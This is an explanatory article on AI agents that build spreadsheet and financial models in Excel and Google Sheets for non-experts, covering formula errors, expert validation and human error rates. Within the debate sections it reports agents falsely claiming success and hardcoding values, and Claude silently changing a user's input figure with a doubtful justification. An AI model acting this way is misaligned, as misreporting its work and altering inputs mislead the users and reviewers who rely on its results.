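# Spreadsheets and financial models built by AI agents without expert checking

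## How a spreadsheet model works and how an AI agent changes it

A spreadsheet is a program, such as Microsoft Excel or Google Sheets, that holds numbers, text and formulas in a grid and recalculates the formulas when a value they depend on changes. People use spreadsheets to keep household budgets, price loans, plan hospital staffing and value companies. The file is called a workbook, and it becomes a *spreadsheet model* when its formulas turn stated assumptions into figures that someone uses to make a decision, such as how much to bid for a business.

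Until recently, anyone who wanted such a model had to write its formulas or find somebody who could. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now all sell *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by themselves, in this case by reading, editing and recalculating a workbook. Google (2026) advertises its agent as able to build an entire spreadsheet from one typed request, and to handle tasks that "previously required expert-level knowledge" of its spreadsheet program. The person who asks for a model may well be a *non-expert*, someone who uses the results but could not rebuild or audit the formulas. If nobody better qualified checks the workbook, its mistakes carry over into the decision. How easy they are to notice depends on what the workbook contains and what the agent leaves in it.

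### Inside a workbook

Every cell has an address made of a column letter and a row number, so B3 is the cell in column B, row 3. A cell holds either a typed value or a formula, which starts with an equals sign. A formula can use the contents of another cell by including its address, which is called a *reference*. A block of cells, such as B3:F3, is a *range*. A reference can also link to another sheet of the same workbook, as `Inputs!B1` does. The typed values that the rest of the model depends on are its *assumptions*. Careful builders put each assumption in one cell, usually on a separate sheet, and make every formula that uses it refer to that cell, so that changing the cell updates every result that depends on it.

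Small details of notation can change a model's results. When a user copies a formula one column to the right, its references also move one column to the right unless dollar signs fix them in place. A reference to an interest rate in `Inputs!B1`, written without dollar signs, becomes `Inputs!C1` in the copy. If C1 is empty, Excel treats it as zero and continues calculating.

A workbook is therefore a program, a set of instructions that a computer executes. Unlike most other programs, it displays its results and hides the instructions by default. A reader sees a grid of figures and has to click on a cell to see how Excel calculated it, or switch to a view that shows all the formulas at once. Excel flags some failures, such as division by zero (`#DIV/0!`) or a reference to a cell that no longer exists (`#REF!`). These are easy to spot, but a valid formula that calculates the wrong thing returns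 a number that looks like all the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a seller wants 400 for the right to receive 100 at the end of each of the next five years. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so the buyer discounts each payment. At a rate of 10%, the buyer divides a payment that arrives after *t* years by 1.10 to the power *t*. The first 100 is then worth 90.91 today, the second 82.64, and the fifth 62.09. Before rounding, the five present-day values add up to 379.08, which is less than 400, so the buyer turns down the offer. This calculation is a small *discounted cash flow* valuation, which converts expected future cash into its worth today.

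In a workbook, the sheet Inputs might hold the discount rate in B1 and the yearly payment in B2. A second sheet lists the years 1 to 5 across B1:F1 and the payments across B2:F2. Row 3 discounts the payments, with `=B2/(1+Inputs!$B$1)^B1` in B3 and copies of that formula in C3:F3. Cell B5 holds the total, `=SUM(B3:F3)`.

Suppose the builder instead writes the exponent as `(B1-1)`. The first payment is then divided by 1.10 to the power zero, which is one, as if it arrived immediately, and every later payment is also treated as arriving a year early. The total becomes 416.99. Excel gives no error message because the formula is valid, and 416.99 is the correct value of a contract that pays at the start of each year, as rent often does. In Excel's built-in PV function, a single optional digit at the end separates the two cases. At a price of 400, the mistake makes a bad purchase look good, so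 it is a *material error*, meaning one large enough to change a decision that rests on the model. At a price of 350, the same mistake would not change the decision.

Another mistake is to paste the correct total, 379.08, over the formula in B5 as a plain number. Nothing on the screen changes. When the buyer later raises the rate to 12%, row 3 recalculates and the five discounted payments add up to 360.48, but B5 still shows 379.08. If the price is 370 that day, a buyer who relies on B5 will overpay.

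The same five payments can go wrong in other ways. The table takes the rate as 10% except where it states otherwise.

| Kind of error | In the example | Model shows | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | The formula treats the first payment as immediate | 416.99 | 379.08 |
| Range error: a formula covers too few, too many or the wrong cells | The total adds B3:E3 and misses year five | 316.99 | 379.08 |
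| Hardcoded value: a number sits where a formula should be | 379.08 sits in the total, and the rate rises to 12% | 379.08 | 360.48 |
| Wrong unit | The rate cell holds 10 (that is, 1,000%) in place of 10% | 10.00 | 379.08 |
| Wrong sign | The payment in year three is −100 | 228.82 | 379.08 |
| Omission | The contract also costs the buyer 50 at the end of year five | 379.08 | 348.03 |
| Wrong assumption | The payer can afford only 80 a year | 379.08 | 303.26 |

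Anyone who can read formulas will find the faulty exponent, the short range and the pasted total in the workbook. The wrong unit is visible in the result, because 10 is far too low a value for 500 of cash due fairly soon. With an omission or a wrong assumption, every formula is in order and the workbook shows the same figure that a correct calculation gives. These errors can be found only by checking the contract or the payer's accounts.

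### Four ways AI enters a workbook

The most limited form of help is a suggested formula. *Introducing formula completion* (Solodkin, 2025) describes how, when a user types an equals sign in Excel, Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot proposes a whole formula based on the headers, tables, formulas and cells nearby. Three months later, Microsoft let users describe the formula they want in words, an option that *Write formulas with natural language using Copilot in Excel* (Privman, 2025) recommends especially to people new to the program. The user can also type a few example results and have Copilot work out a formula for the rest of the column. As Microsoft explains in *Turn Copilot formula suggestions on or off in Excel*, this inserts a formula rather than pasted values, so the results update when the data change.

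A suggested formula is an ordinary formula that a reviewer can read, in a place the user chose. Before accepting it, the user sees a preview of the result and a short description of the formula's purpose. That might be too little in the discounting example, because "present value of the payments" fairly describes both 379.08 and 416.99. Solodkin's advice to give Copilot clear labels matters here, because a header such as "end of year 1" specifies the timing, which "year 1" leaves open.

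A cell function that sends a question to a language model looks like a formula but works differently. Google (2025) introduced one in June 2025. The user types `=AI("Categorize the customer inquiry as a compliment, exchange request, or return request.", C2)`, and the model's reply appears in the cell. A reviewer can read the question and see which cells went with it, but the cell doesn't contain the steps that led to the answer. The reviewer can only check the answer by doing the task again another way.

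These functions also fit poorly with recalculation. In Google's version, the reply does not update when its source cell changes, and the cell shows that it is out of sync until the user refreshes it. But according to Google, a user who joins cell contents into the wording of the question gets no prompt to refresh when those cells change. Google Sheets' version history also records the generated text as the user's own edit, so a reviewer checking who wrote a cell will find the user's name.

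Microsoft's `=COPILOT` function, on trial from August 2025, could return a different result each time Excel recalculated. Microsoft acknowledged this and told users not to use it for numerical calculations. When the newsletter Office Watch asked it to "sum the numbers above", it answered 15 for no reason the testers could find, and adding the word "all" changed the answer (*Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands*). Microsoft withdrew the function on 14 September 2026, before it had reached ordinary subscribers, and directed users to the Copilot side pane (*Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available*, 2026). Google still offers its own function, which is kept out of most calculations because it returns only text and users cannot nest it inside another formula. It can still affect totals indirectly, such as when a formula adds up all the expenses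 that the model has labelled "travel".

An agent in the strict sense writes formulas into the workbook and lets the spreadsheet program calculate them. The user types a request in a side panel. The agent reads the sheets, plans the work, and fills in cells through an add-in, an extension that runs inside Excel. Excel recalculates, and the agent reads the new results, repairs what looks broken, and reports what it did. Microsoft says in *What is Copilot in Excel?* that Copilot can "plan, run, and verify results directly in your workbook". An agent can also work on an open workbook from outside Excel. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, the company's coding agent, Codex, can edit an open workbook through OpenAI's Excel add-in while also using code and local files.

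Because an agent like this runs its calculations in Excel, people can trace the assumptions and audit the formulas, as OpenAI points out in *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). In the example, anyone could read the faulty exponent in B3. But the number of formulas makes review difficult. A user who receives a single suggested formula is already thinking about that cell, whereas an agent can deliver several sheets of linked formulas at once to someone who has not thought about any of them.

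The instructions behind those formulas may not be saved in the file either. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* states that the add-in keeps its chat history in the user's browser and that its activity does not appear in the audit logs Anthropic gives to large organisations, although a separate interface for compliance teams does cover it. A colleague who opens the workbook a month later can see that the model discounts from the start of the year, but would need the chat history on the user's machine to find out whether the user asked for that or the agent chose it.

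The remaining route leaves the least record of the calculation, because an AI system does it outside the workbook, in a chat window or a script, and the result goes in as bare numbers. In 2025 the modelling consultant Liam Bastick gave ChatGPT and Copilot a simple sheet of inputs and asked for an income statement. As he reported in FM magazine's *Financial modelling with AI*, ChatGPT's figures matched his own, but Copilot got depreciation wrong, which made the totals below it wrong too. Requests for results rather than formulas tended to produce hardcoded values. When he then asked for the formulas, they often gave different numbers. He complained that a reviewer would have to rebuild such a model to check it, which defeats the purpose of having a machine build it.

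The tools that Bastick tried are well out of date, and today's add-ins write live formulas, but some users still paste in results. Copilot in Excel has a chat mode that keeps its answers in the side panel, from which a user can copy them. The end of `=COPILOT` also encouraged pasting. In *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*, Office Watch objected that a formula stays in the workbook for everyone to see, while somebody has to read a chat answer, judge it and paste it in by hand. It still advised readers to turn their old results into static values before the deadline, which was sensible but will have left hardcoded values in many workbooks.

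One product can do several of these things in the same afternoon, so the tool's name is a poor guide to what is in the cells. A quick way to check for hardcoded values is to change the rate and see whether the total changes.

### The products and how many people use them

Copilot in Excel has gone furthest towards making the agent the normal way to work. Microsoft announced the Windows release in January 2026, a month after the web version (tmobrien, *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop*, 2026). On 22 April the agent became the default for the main paying Copilot customers, and subscribers to the cheaper personal and family plans also got it (Microsoft, *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*, 2026). It runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An employer cannot switch it off in Excel alone, because the setting covers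 Copilot Chat as a whole.

Google launched its rival, Gemini in Sheets, on the same day in April, at first only in English and in the United States. It reported a success rate of about 70% on a public set of spreadsheet tasks in the launch announcement. By 18 June it was adding 28 languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Arabic (*Expanded language support for building and editing spreadsheets with Gemini*, 2026).

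OpenAI released a trial version of ChatGPT for Excel on 5 March 2026. On 5 May it opened the tool and a Google Sheets version to every plan, including the free one. Claude for Excel began as a research preview on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to heise online's *Anthropic brings AI assistant Claude as an Excel add-in*. Anthropic now sells it with all its paid plans. Its help page includes the sample request "Build a three-statement model from this trial balance". Such a model is a linked forecast of a company's profit and loss, balance sheet and cash flow, and accountants train for some time before they can build one well.

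Few figures on use are available, and the best of them cover much more than spreadsheets. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that customers were paying for more than 30 million Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, a licence that also covers other programs such as Word and Outlook. The large buyers it named included the accounting firm KPMG, which is extending Copilot across a workforce of more than 276,000, and the bank HSBC, with 200,000 seats. By October, Copilot had more than five times as many daily users as a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The only figure for Excel itself is that each user's weekly attempts with Copilot rose by 67% in the month before the April release, and Microsoft did not give the starting level. It seems safe to conclude that millions of people have access to an agent that can work in their spreadsheets, but nobody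 knows how many have let one build a model that they could not have built themselves.

In *AI Agents in Excel* (2026), the financial advisory firm Kroll predicts that agents will let more people build and question financial models, and warns that this will lead to inconsistent logic and undocumented changes. Kroll sells model reviews, so it stands to gain from the warning, but its reasoning is sound because most people learned to read formulas by writing them, and agents remove the need to write them.

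The companies that sell these tools also warn about their use. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* lists creating financial models among Copilot's uses, but the company's page of common questions tells users to avoid Copilot for decisions in finance. Anthropic gives a three-statement model as a sample request for its add-in, then a few paragraphs later recommends against using the add-in for audit-critical calculations "without verification". OpenAI asks users to review formulas, calculations and changed cells before relying on them, but a non-expert is by definition unable to review the formulas.

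### What counts as a check

*Expert validation* means a check of a model's logic, inputs and results by a qualified person who did not build it. For the five payments, that person would read the formula in B3 and confirm that the copies to its right follow the same pattern. They would recalculate the total separately, with a calculator or Excel's PV function. They would also check that the total falls when they raise the rate, and that setting one payment to zero reduces the total by exactly that payment's present value. Finally, they would check the contract to see when the payments arrive, whether there are five of them, and what the buyer owes in return.

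Someone who only glances at the output judges whether the figure looks reasonable, and for five payments of 100 nearly anything between 300 and 500 does. They will catch the total of 10.00 and might catch 228.82, but they will miss 416.99, 316.99, the stale 379.08 and any omission. Neat formatting probably makes errors even easier to miss, since people are used to taking a tidy workbook as a sign of a careful builder.

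The approval steps in the new products fall between the two. Gemini shows the user a plan and a template outline to review, as Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets* describes. ChatGPT asks for permission before it changes a workbook, and Claude warns the user before it overwrites data. These steps protect well against an agent wrecking an existing file, but much less against a wrong formula, because the user approves a description in plain words. "Discount five annual payments of 100 at 10%" accurately describes both the model that gives 379.08 and the one that gives 416.99.

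## Three views on how much checking an agent-built model needs

If approving an agent's plan doesn't catch a wrong formula, somebody has to look further, and people who work with spreadsheets disagree about who. Many professional modellers want a qualified person to validate any model that a serious decision rests on. Some developers and finance practitioners point out that people do this job badly today, and think that agents with automated checks might do better. A group of researchers, most of them at Microsoft, worry less about wrong figures than about users who stop thinking once the figures look right.

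### An expert should validate any model behind a serious decision

Ian Schnoor runs the Financial Modeling Institute, which examines and accredits financial modelers, and he likes the new AI tools. In *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), he says AI first became able to build strong models in February 2026. "Not perfect, but very good," he says. "Before that, AI tools were lousy." Part of the reason was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that he and two colleagues tried on their webcast. Microsoft also upgraded Copilot that month, according to ICAEW's *Getting the best from Copilot with Claude and ChatGPT*.

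His advice has changed much less than his opinion of the tools. He still wants accountants to treat an agent's model as a draft and check it closely. He describes building with an agent as telling it to do what you would have done anyway, such as rejecting one way of forecasting revenue and asking for another. He thinks you can't build a good model that way "unless you already know how to".

He also thinks agents have bad habits. Schnoor, in *Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI*, a webinar for ICAEW in May 2026, listed five that he said every agent had shown so far. He had given examples of them in ICAEW's *AI in Excel* (2026):

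- Agents take shortcuts, such as typing a number into a cell that needed a formula.
- They write overbuilt formulas. One agent answered a problem with two giant lines of code, which took Schnoor and his colleagues a while to understand.
- Their formulas are often inflexible. When Schnoor asked for a formula to tidy up 1,000 rows of data, the agent wrote 1,000 different ones, all with hardcoded values inside them.
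- They give different answers to the same problem. Of three attempts, one might be right, another wrong, and the third right in principle but far too complicated.
- They are extremely overconfident. An agent will report success when its answer is clearly wrong, and admit the mistake only to someone who knows how to challenge it.

The examples date from January, before the improvement that impressed him. By May he thought much more highly of the tools but had not changed the list. The improved tools may well have the same habits, but the webinar's slides include no figures for how often any of them occurs.

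A more basic problem for people who can't read formulas is that they have few ways to check them. Patrick O'Beirne is a consultant and long-standing contributor to the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), which collects reports of spreadsheet failures. In *ChatGPT and Excel*, O'Beirne (2023) observed that people who ask a chatbot for a formula often can't write or understand it themselves, "so all they can do is test". One chatbot gave him a lookup formula that worked in the first row but lacked dollar signs, so the range it searched moved down the sheet with each copy until the results became errors. A beginner might not look at the copies, and would need to understand how references move to identify the cause. O'Beirne advised readers to ask a human expert about formulas they can't follow.

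Although the chatbots of 2023 are long out of date, testing still has the same limits. The model in the worked example treats every payment as arriving a year early. A careful non-expert might raise the discount rate to see whether the total falls. It does, as it would in the correct model, so the user is reassured. Comparing the total with an answer known to be right would be a better test, but the user doesn't have that answer.

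Checking a sample of cells may not be enough either. In FM magazine, Liam Bastick argued that AI errors don't turn up in logical places, so a reviewer who finds one has to check everything. Simon Thorne and Angela Collins, who analysed 121 spreadsheet failures from EuSpRIG's archive, expect AI to change the pattern of error. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (2026), they accept that it may reduce small slips such as typing mistakes. But an agent that gets a formula wrong may repeat the mistake throughout the workbook, which makes it harder to spot than an error in a single cell.

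Matan Feldman, whose firm Wall Street Prep trains investment bankers, adds that the tools make it tempting to hand over too much. In *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling*, Feldman (2026) was most worried by slightly wrong historical figures that still added up to the correct subtotals. He tested Opus 4.6, the same model that won Schnoor over, and rated it below a weak junior analyst. The two men disagree sharply about the tool's quality but give nearly the same advice about checking its output.

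Both also sell modelling skills, and their organisations would lose business if agents made those skills unnecessary. In his slides, Schnoor recommends his institute's accreditation as the best way to "future-proof your career" and ends with a discount code for it. Feldman's article has several advertisements for courses.

Some health economists, who build spreadsheet models to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost, say the same thing, though they have less to gain from saying it. *Validating Generative AI (Claude-in-Excel Add-in) for Building Health Economic Models in Excel* describes an attempt to rebuild four published models with Claude. The work took an experienced modeller four to eight hours. The researchers concluded that the add-in was a capable assistant but still needed supervision by an experienced health economist.

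### Agents with automated checks may be safer than current practice

Many spreadsheets never get anything like the validation that Schnoor recommends. For those, the useful comparison is between an agent's model and the unreviewed one that a busy, self-taught colleague would have built. The agent's model could contain a fair number of mistakes and still be better.

Nobody seems to have made this case in full for people who can't read formulas. The modellers who changed their minds about agents in 2026 are the most likely to have made it, but they don't go that far. Thomas Grossman, who teaches business analytics at the University of San Francisco, co-wrote a 2025 study that found ChatGPT very limited at building spreadsheet models. A year later, he and a colleague gave Claude's Excel add-in five business problems, with prompts as simple as a request for a complete analysis with formulas.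 They were "positively gobsmacked" by the results (Grossman and Hsu, 2026, *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*). Claude produced a model in minutes for the hardest problem, which had once taken Grossman half a day.

On these small, fairly well-defined problems, a short request was enough to get a good model without expert steering, which counts against one part of Schnoor's argument. But Grossman and Hsu could tell the models were good because they already had correct ones to compare them with. They call the tool's value "questionable" for a beginner who can't judge the output.

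One incident explains Grossman and Hsu's caution. In the hardest problem, Claude changed one of the input figures, which affected the answer only in the sixth significant digit. When they asked why, Claude replied that the change made its calculation more stable. Grossman, an expert in that kind of calculation, didn't believe it, but he and Hsu thought someone without his background might "nod their head and think they learned something".

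Lauren Pearl, a finance chief for start-ups, had told her newsletter readers that AI was bad at Excel. A week later, Pearl (2026) reported in *Okay... I was wrong* that a newer Claude model had given her consistent formulas and useful advice on design. She decided she could trust the results because she could read the formulas and write tests for them. She then considered using AI to write software, where she lacks expertise, and concluded that "someone else's lack of expertise is what makes it dangerous".

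A fuller argument for agents has to combine narrower claims, some of the best of which come from people who would reject the conclusion. O'Beirne says that most spreadsheet users lack the training they need and overrate their own skills. Thorne and Collins say that even careful people make mistakes, that checking their own work does not remove them, and that many organisations have spent decades telling staff to be more careful, without success. If they are right, agents are replacing poor practice.

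Agents may also avoid some extreme errors. Albert Menkveld (2026) compared estimates by AI systems and human researchers in a finance study. Only the human results had a long tail of absurd values, some below minus 100,000%. He called this a "benevolent type of AI error". But the finding concerns research estimates rather than spreadsheet models, and a non-expert can spot an absurd value.

Some sources say that AI can also do part of the checking. Schnoor's own slides say that it can find inconsistent formulas that a tired person would miss after a 12-hour build. *Spreadsheets Are Hot Again*, a conference talk, describes an Excel agent that can inspect its own results and fix errors. The accounting firm PwC (2026) advertises an agent that traces the logic of a large workbook from sheet to sheet and explains the results. Academic developers are more cautious. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a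 set of test tasks for agents, suggests that agents could help detect costly errors but warns about relying on them without human oversight. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), a project to train better agents, calls for human review and a clear log of edits.

In *Gun Turrets on a Sailing Ship*, written for the modelling software company Tracelight, Peter Fuller says that AI models are "already good enough to do serious work in spreadsheets". He thinks the bottleneck is review, because AI can produce a workbook faster than anyone can read it and there is no standard set of tests to run on the result. He proposes software, of the kind Tracelight is building, that compares versions, traces figures to their sources and looks for errors. He still expects people to read the formulas, because analysts "can't review what they can't read".

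Nicolas Boucher, who writes a newsletter on AI in finance, compares an agent to a newly hired analyst in *90% of financial modelers disagree with me on this*. Managers expect a new analyst to make some mistakes, and firms handle them through sign-offs, reconciliations and review by colleagues. He would check AI's work the same way, and would use AI wherever it saves more time than the review takes, which he estimates is true of 90% of finance tasks. He says a second AI model can do some of the checking and will catch things a person would miss.

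Boucher suspects that some of the experts who warn about AI are protecting their own position. That suspicion is reasonable given what Schnoor and Feldman sell, but the same issue of his newsletter opens with an advertisement for AI modelling software that promises scenarios "without a single formula". More importantly, his argument is narrower than it first seems. He agrees that AI should not make a multi-million decision unsupervised, and he leaves the last 10 to 15 minutes of validation to his reader, who works in finance and can presumably tell a good formula from a bad one. Without such a reader, the only review is one AI system checking another.

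The comparison with current practice also depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Someone who would have built a bad workbook alone may well be better off with an agent, but someone who would have paid an accountant, or who would have had no model and known they were guessing, may be worse off. The number of models people build matters too, and Fuller expects cheaper analysis to create demand for more of it. If agents halved the share of models with a material error but people built three times as many models, the number in use with a material error would rise by 50%.

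### Even a correct model is unsafe if its user cannot explain it

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, starts by granting much of what the optimists say. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls AI's factual errors "gaps we know how to plug". Models keep improving, they can pass their arithmetic to a calculator, and designers can build tools that help users find and fix the remaining errors. AI might even remove some of the traditional causes of spreadsheet error. This was a forecast, made well before agents could build a decent model.

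The authors worry about work that has no single right answer, such as designing a spreadsheet, where choosing between many reasonable options takes judgement. People tend to accept the first result that seems good enough, and the authors cite studies in which people who use AI tools produce more similar work. An output with no obvious errors gives the user little reason to stop and think. They argue that more reliable AI makes the problem worse, because people hand over more of the work and get less practice at the judgement they need for the rest.

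At a discount rate of 10%, the five payments of 100 are worth 379.08, and at 7% they are worth 410.02. The seller wants 400, so the choice of rate decides whether the buyer should accept. Suppose an agent picks 7% and builds a workbook with no mistakes. A buyer who doesn't know what the rate stands for will see a value above the price and accept, without realising that the agent has in effect judged how risky the payer is.

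Sarkar and his colleagues distinguish expertise in the spreadsheet program, in methods of analysis, and in the subject the data describe. A non-expert may be strong in the last of these. A shop owner who could never write a discounting formula may know that the payer can afford only 80 a year, which an outside modeller would not learn from the cells. This seems the best reason to keep the user involved even when an expert reviews the formulas.

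The paper's proposed remedy is software that presents its user with objections. The prototype helps users draw up shortlists, such as candidates for a job. It suggests criteria, ranks the rows of a table by them, and attaches to each criterion a short criticism, called a *provocation*, that points out a weakness or an alternative. For the five payments, a provocation might be that the purchase looks good at 7% and bad at 10%, with a question about how sure the buyer is that the payer will pay. The prototype does not attempt anything this complex. The paper's example is a family choosing bad films to laugh at.

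Sarkar's group also accept that provocations are the wrong tool for a plain mistake, such as a faulty exponent, which calls for something that helps people find errors. Sarkar had worked on that too. *ColDeco* (2023) observed that code-writing AI was useful only when an expert programmer could evaluate and repair the results, and asked how to help less skilled users do the same. His later work with Ian Drosos, *It makes you think* (2025), tried provocations with 24 people on a shortlisting task. It reported that they prompted critical thinking but did not measure the size of the effect. The idea has since spread, and according to *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026), many researchers now want AI systems to support deliberation "instead of simply producing answers".

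Four of the 2024 paper's five authors worked at Microsoft Research. They showed some independence by warning about the kind of product their employer sells, but they also described its errors as fixable and proposed features for it.

Expertise does not always prevent this problem. In *I'm a 30-Year FP&A Exec*, Jeff Altman (2026), who has spent 30 years in financial planning, admits that he broke a model he was building with Claude. The first version was good, but he kept asking for one more adjustment or chart until the numbers no longer matched. By then, he writes, "I wasn't even sure what I was trying to show anymore".

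Thorne and Collins found a similar loss in a case that didn't involve AI. Staff at a racecourse used a spreadsheet to position the starting barrier, and the experienced ones knew that it needed a correction for the 2,400-metre Hobart Cup. They left, nobody had written the correction down, and in 2026 the horses ran about 37 metres short. Somebody had once understood that spreadsheet, but Thorne and Collins fear that perhaps nobody will ever understand a workbook built by an agent.

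A sceptic could reply that people routinely rely on calculations they can't explain, and that few borrowers could derive their monthly mortgage payment. They can rely on it because the lender's formula is standard and many other people have checked it, which isn't true of a workbook that an agent has just written. An objection that is harder to answer is that users may mistake an explanation for understanding. Claude gave Grossman and Hsu a fluent reason for the number it had changed, and a user who repeated that reason to a board would have sounded well informed.

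Sarkar's concern is also a problem for those who want an expert to check everything. Grossman and Hsu believe that people become experts by struggling with hard problems, and agents now take the struggle away. They don't know where the next generation of reviewers will come from.

### What they agree on, and which facts would settle the rest

Nobody in this debate wants experts to audit low-stakes spreadsheets such as holiday budgets. Thorne and Collins would match scrutiny to the importance of the decision, not the size of the workbook, so a small sheet that sets a tax rate would get more attention than a large one that informs very little. Boucher sorts tasks into low, medium and high risk, rating quick internal comparisons low and statutory filings high. Sarkar's side reaches a similar position less directly. In the trial with 24 people, how users experienced provocations depended partly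 on how important and urgent the task was, and users would soon find software unbearable if it questioned every trivial choice.

Even this agreement assumes that someone can tell how much depends on a model. Boucher's categories are based on the type of document, but a quick internal comparison may decide a purchase. A non-expert is probably good at judging how much money is involved but poor at judging how close the decision is. For example, the price determines whether the timing error in the five payments is harmless or expensive.

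Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The case for agents depends on people being bad at building and checking spreadsheets, and the worse they are, the lower the standard an agent has to meet. The kinds of mistakes agents make also matter, above all how often a wrong total looks believable.

Schnoor and O'Beirne assume that non-experts will miss such errors. If a better interface could help ordinary users find them, the case for calling in an expert would be much weaker. Boucher's plan depends on a second AI model detecting the first one's errors, which it may not do if both tend to make the same mistakes.

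Who is responsible for a model's errors is only partly a question of fact. Schnoor often points out that airliners have been able to fly themselves for decades and still carry two pilots, partly because an autopilot can't be held accountable. Fuller, who is much keener on automation, lists taking the blame among the things people can still do for a firm. Neither explains who should take the blame when the only person involved could not have found the mistake.

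## How often people get spreadsheets wrong without AI

In the 1980s, researchers began measuring how often people get spreadsheets wrong. Some gave volunteers small problems with known answers, some checked workbooks that companies were already using, and others planted mistakes to see how many a reviewer would find. People did badly enough to strengthen the case for using agents, but the best-known figure, that 94% of business spreadsheets contain errors, is weaker evidence than it sounds.

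### Experiments with known answers

In an experiment published in 1987, Brown and Gould asked nine experienced spreadsheet users to build three models each from written descriptions. Raymond Panko (2016) reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that 44% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors, or 63% if leaving out something the model needed counts as an error.

Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected studies of spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists experiments with about 1,000 participants in all, in which 51% of the finished spreadsheets contained errors. Most of these spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells.

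Many of the participants were undergraduates, and more experienced people might do better. Panko and a colleague, Ralph Sprague, tested this with a deliberately easy problem about building two walls. Undergraduates got 35% of their spreadsheets wrong, and so did business students with little spreadsheet experience. Business students with at least 250 hours of experience got 24% wrong. Panko reports no significant difference between the groups, but the experienced group had only 17 people, four of whom made errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

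About half of the errors in the wall problem were omissions. The instructions gave the crew size, the hours worked each day and the number of days, and people forgot to multiply by one of the three. The resulting formula was valid but gave too low a cost.

Researchers also count errors per cell. Across 14 experiments with 967 people working alone, Panko found an average *cell error rate* of 3.9%, or about one cell in 26. Programmers make errors at a similar rate, in 1.9% to 3.7% of their lines of code in the large industry datasets he cites. He concludes that people make mistakes at roughly this rate in any moderately complex mental task, and that trying harder helps only a little.

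Working in groups sometimes reduces errors a lot. In one of Panko's experiments, 86% of people working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27% of groups of three. But in an earlier experiment, pairs did no better than individuals, and 64% of groups of four still made errors.

People also underestimate how likely they are to have made a mistake. Panko and Featherman asked spreadsheet builders to estimate the chance that they had made an error. The median answer was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers later told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

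### From one cell to a whole workbook

A small error rate per cell can make an error somewhere in the workbook very likely. Suppose each cell has a chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. Then all *n* cells in the workbook are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Independent cells | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 3.9% wrong |
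|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 22% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Panko uses this reasoning to argue that large spreadsheets almost certainly contain a wrong result. Real workbooks are large enough for this argument to apply. Among the thousands that lawyers obtained from the energy company Enron, those with formulas averaged more than 2,200 formula cells each.

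But errors in a workbook's cells are not independent. The five discounting cells in the worked example are copies of one formula, so a wrong exponent in the first is repeated in the rest. If each cell had an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 4.9%. The true chance is closer to 1%, because the builder wrote only one formula, though they could also make a mistake when copying it.

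The difference is much larger in a whole workbook. With 1,000 independent formula cells and a 1% error rate, an error is practically certain. If those cells contain 100 different formulas, each copied across ten cells, the chance of an error falls to 63%. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) notes that each mistake in an audit of 50 working spreadsheets affected about ten cells on average, so ten is a realistic number.

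Letting *n* stand for the number of different formulas fixes this. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) did this for a few workbooks and still found error probabilities between 78% and 97%, excluding one workbook that relied mainly on automated scripts. Copying formulas makes an error less likely than the simple calculation suggests, but it also spreads any error.

Errors also cluster by person. At 3.9% per cell, the formula predicts an error in 63% of 25-cell spreadsheets and 86% of 50-cell ones, well above the 51% that Panko found in experiments. The 3.9% and 51% averages come from slightly different sets of studies, but a gap in this direction makes sense if some builders make several mistakes and others make none.

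### Workbooks in real use

Laboratory results may not carry over to offices. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) point out that volunteers build a small spreadsheet in one sitting and rarely use it again. At work, teams often build much larger ones over a long period and use them repeatedly, which gives the teams more chances both to make mistakes and to notice them.

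The three researchers, from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, had already audited 50 workbooks that organisations were using. They found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on what they counted as an error. They had no access to the builders and sometimes let a suspicious formula pass because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

They fixed this in a second audit, described in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007). Two consulting companies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college each found five volunteers, who each supplied a workbook. Two researchers audited every workbook separately, with the help of auditing software. They pooled their findings, then discussed each suspected error with the person who had built the workbook.

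They looked for faulty logic, references to the wrong cells, copying mistakes, wrong input data and formulas that relied on blank cells. They ignored most numbers typed into formulas, since these were bad practice but unlikely to be errors. They corrected each confirmed error and recorded how much the correction changed the most important figure that depended on it.

The researchers raised 381 issues and, after talking to the builders, classed 117 as errors. Nine of the 25 workbooks had no errors. Of the 117 errors, 47 made no difference to any figure, often because the formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right value. The other 70 were in 11 workbooks. Most of these changed the affected figure by less than 10%, but eight workbooks had at least one error that changed a figure by more. The largest error in money terms was over $110 million.

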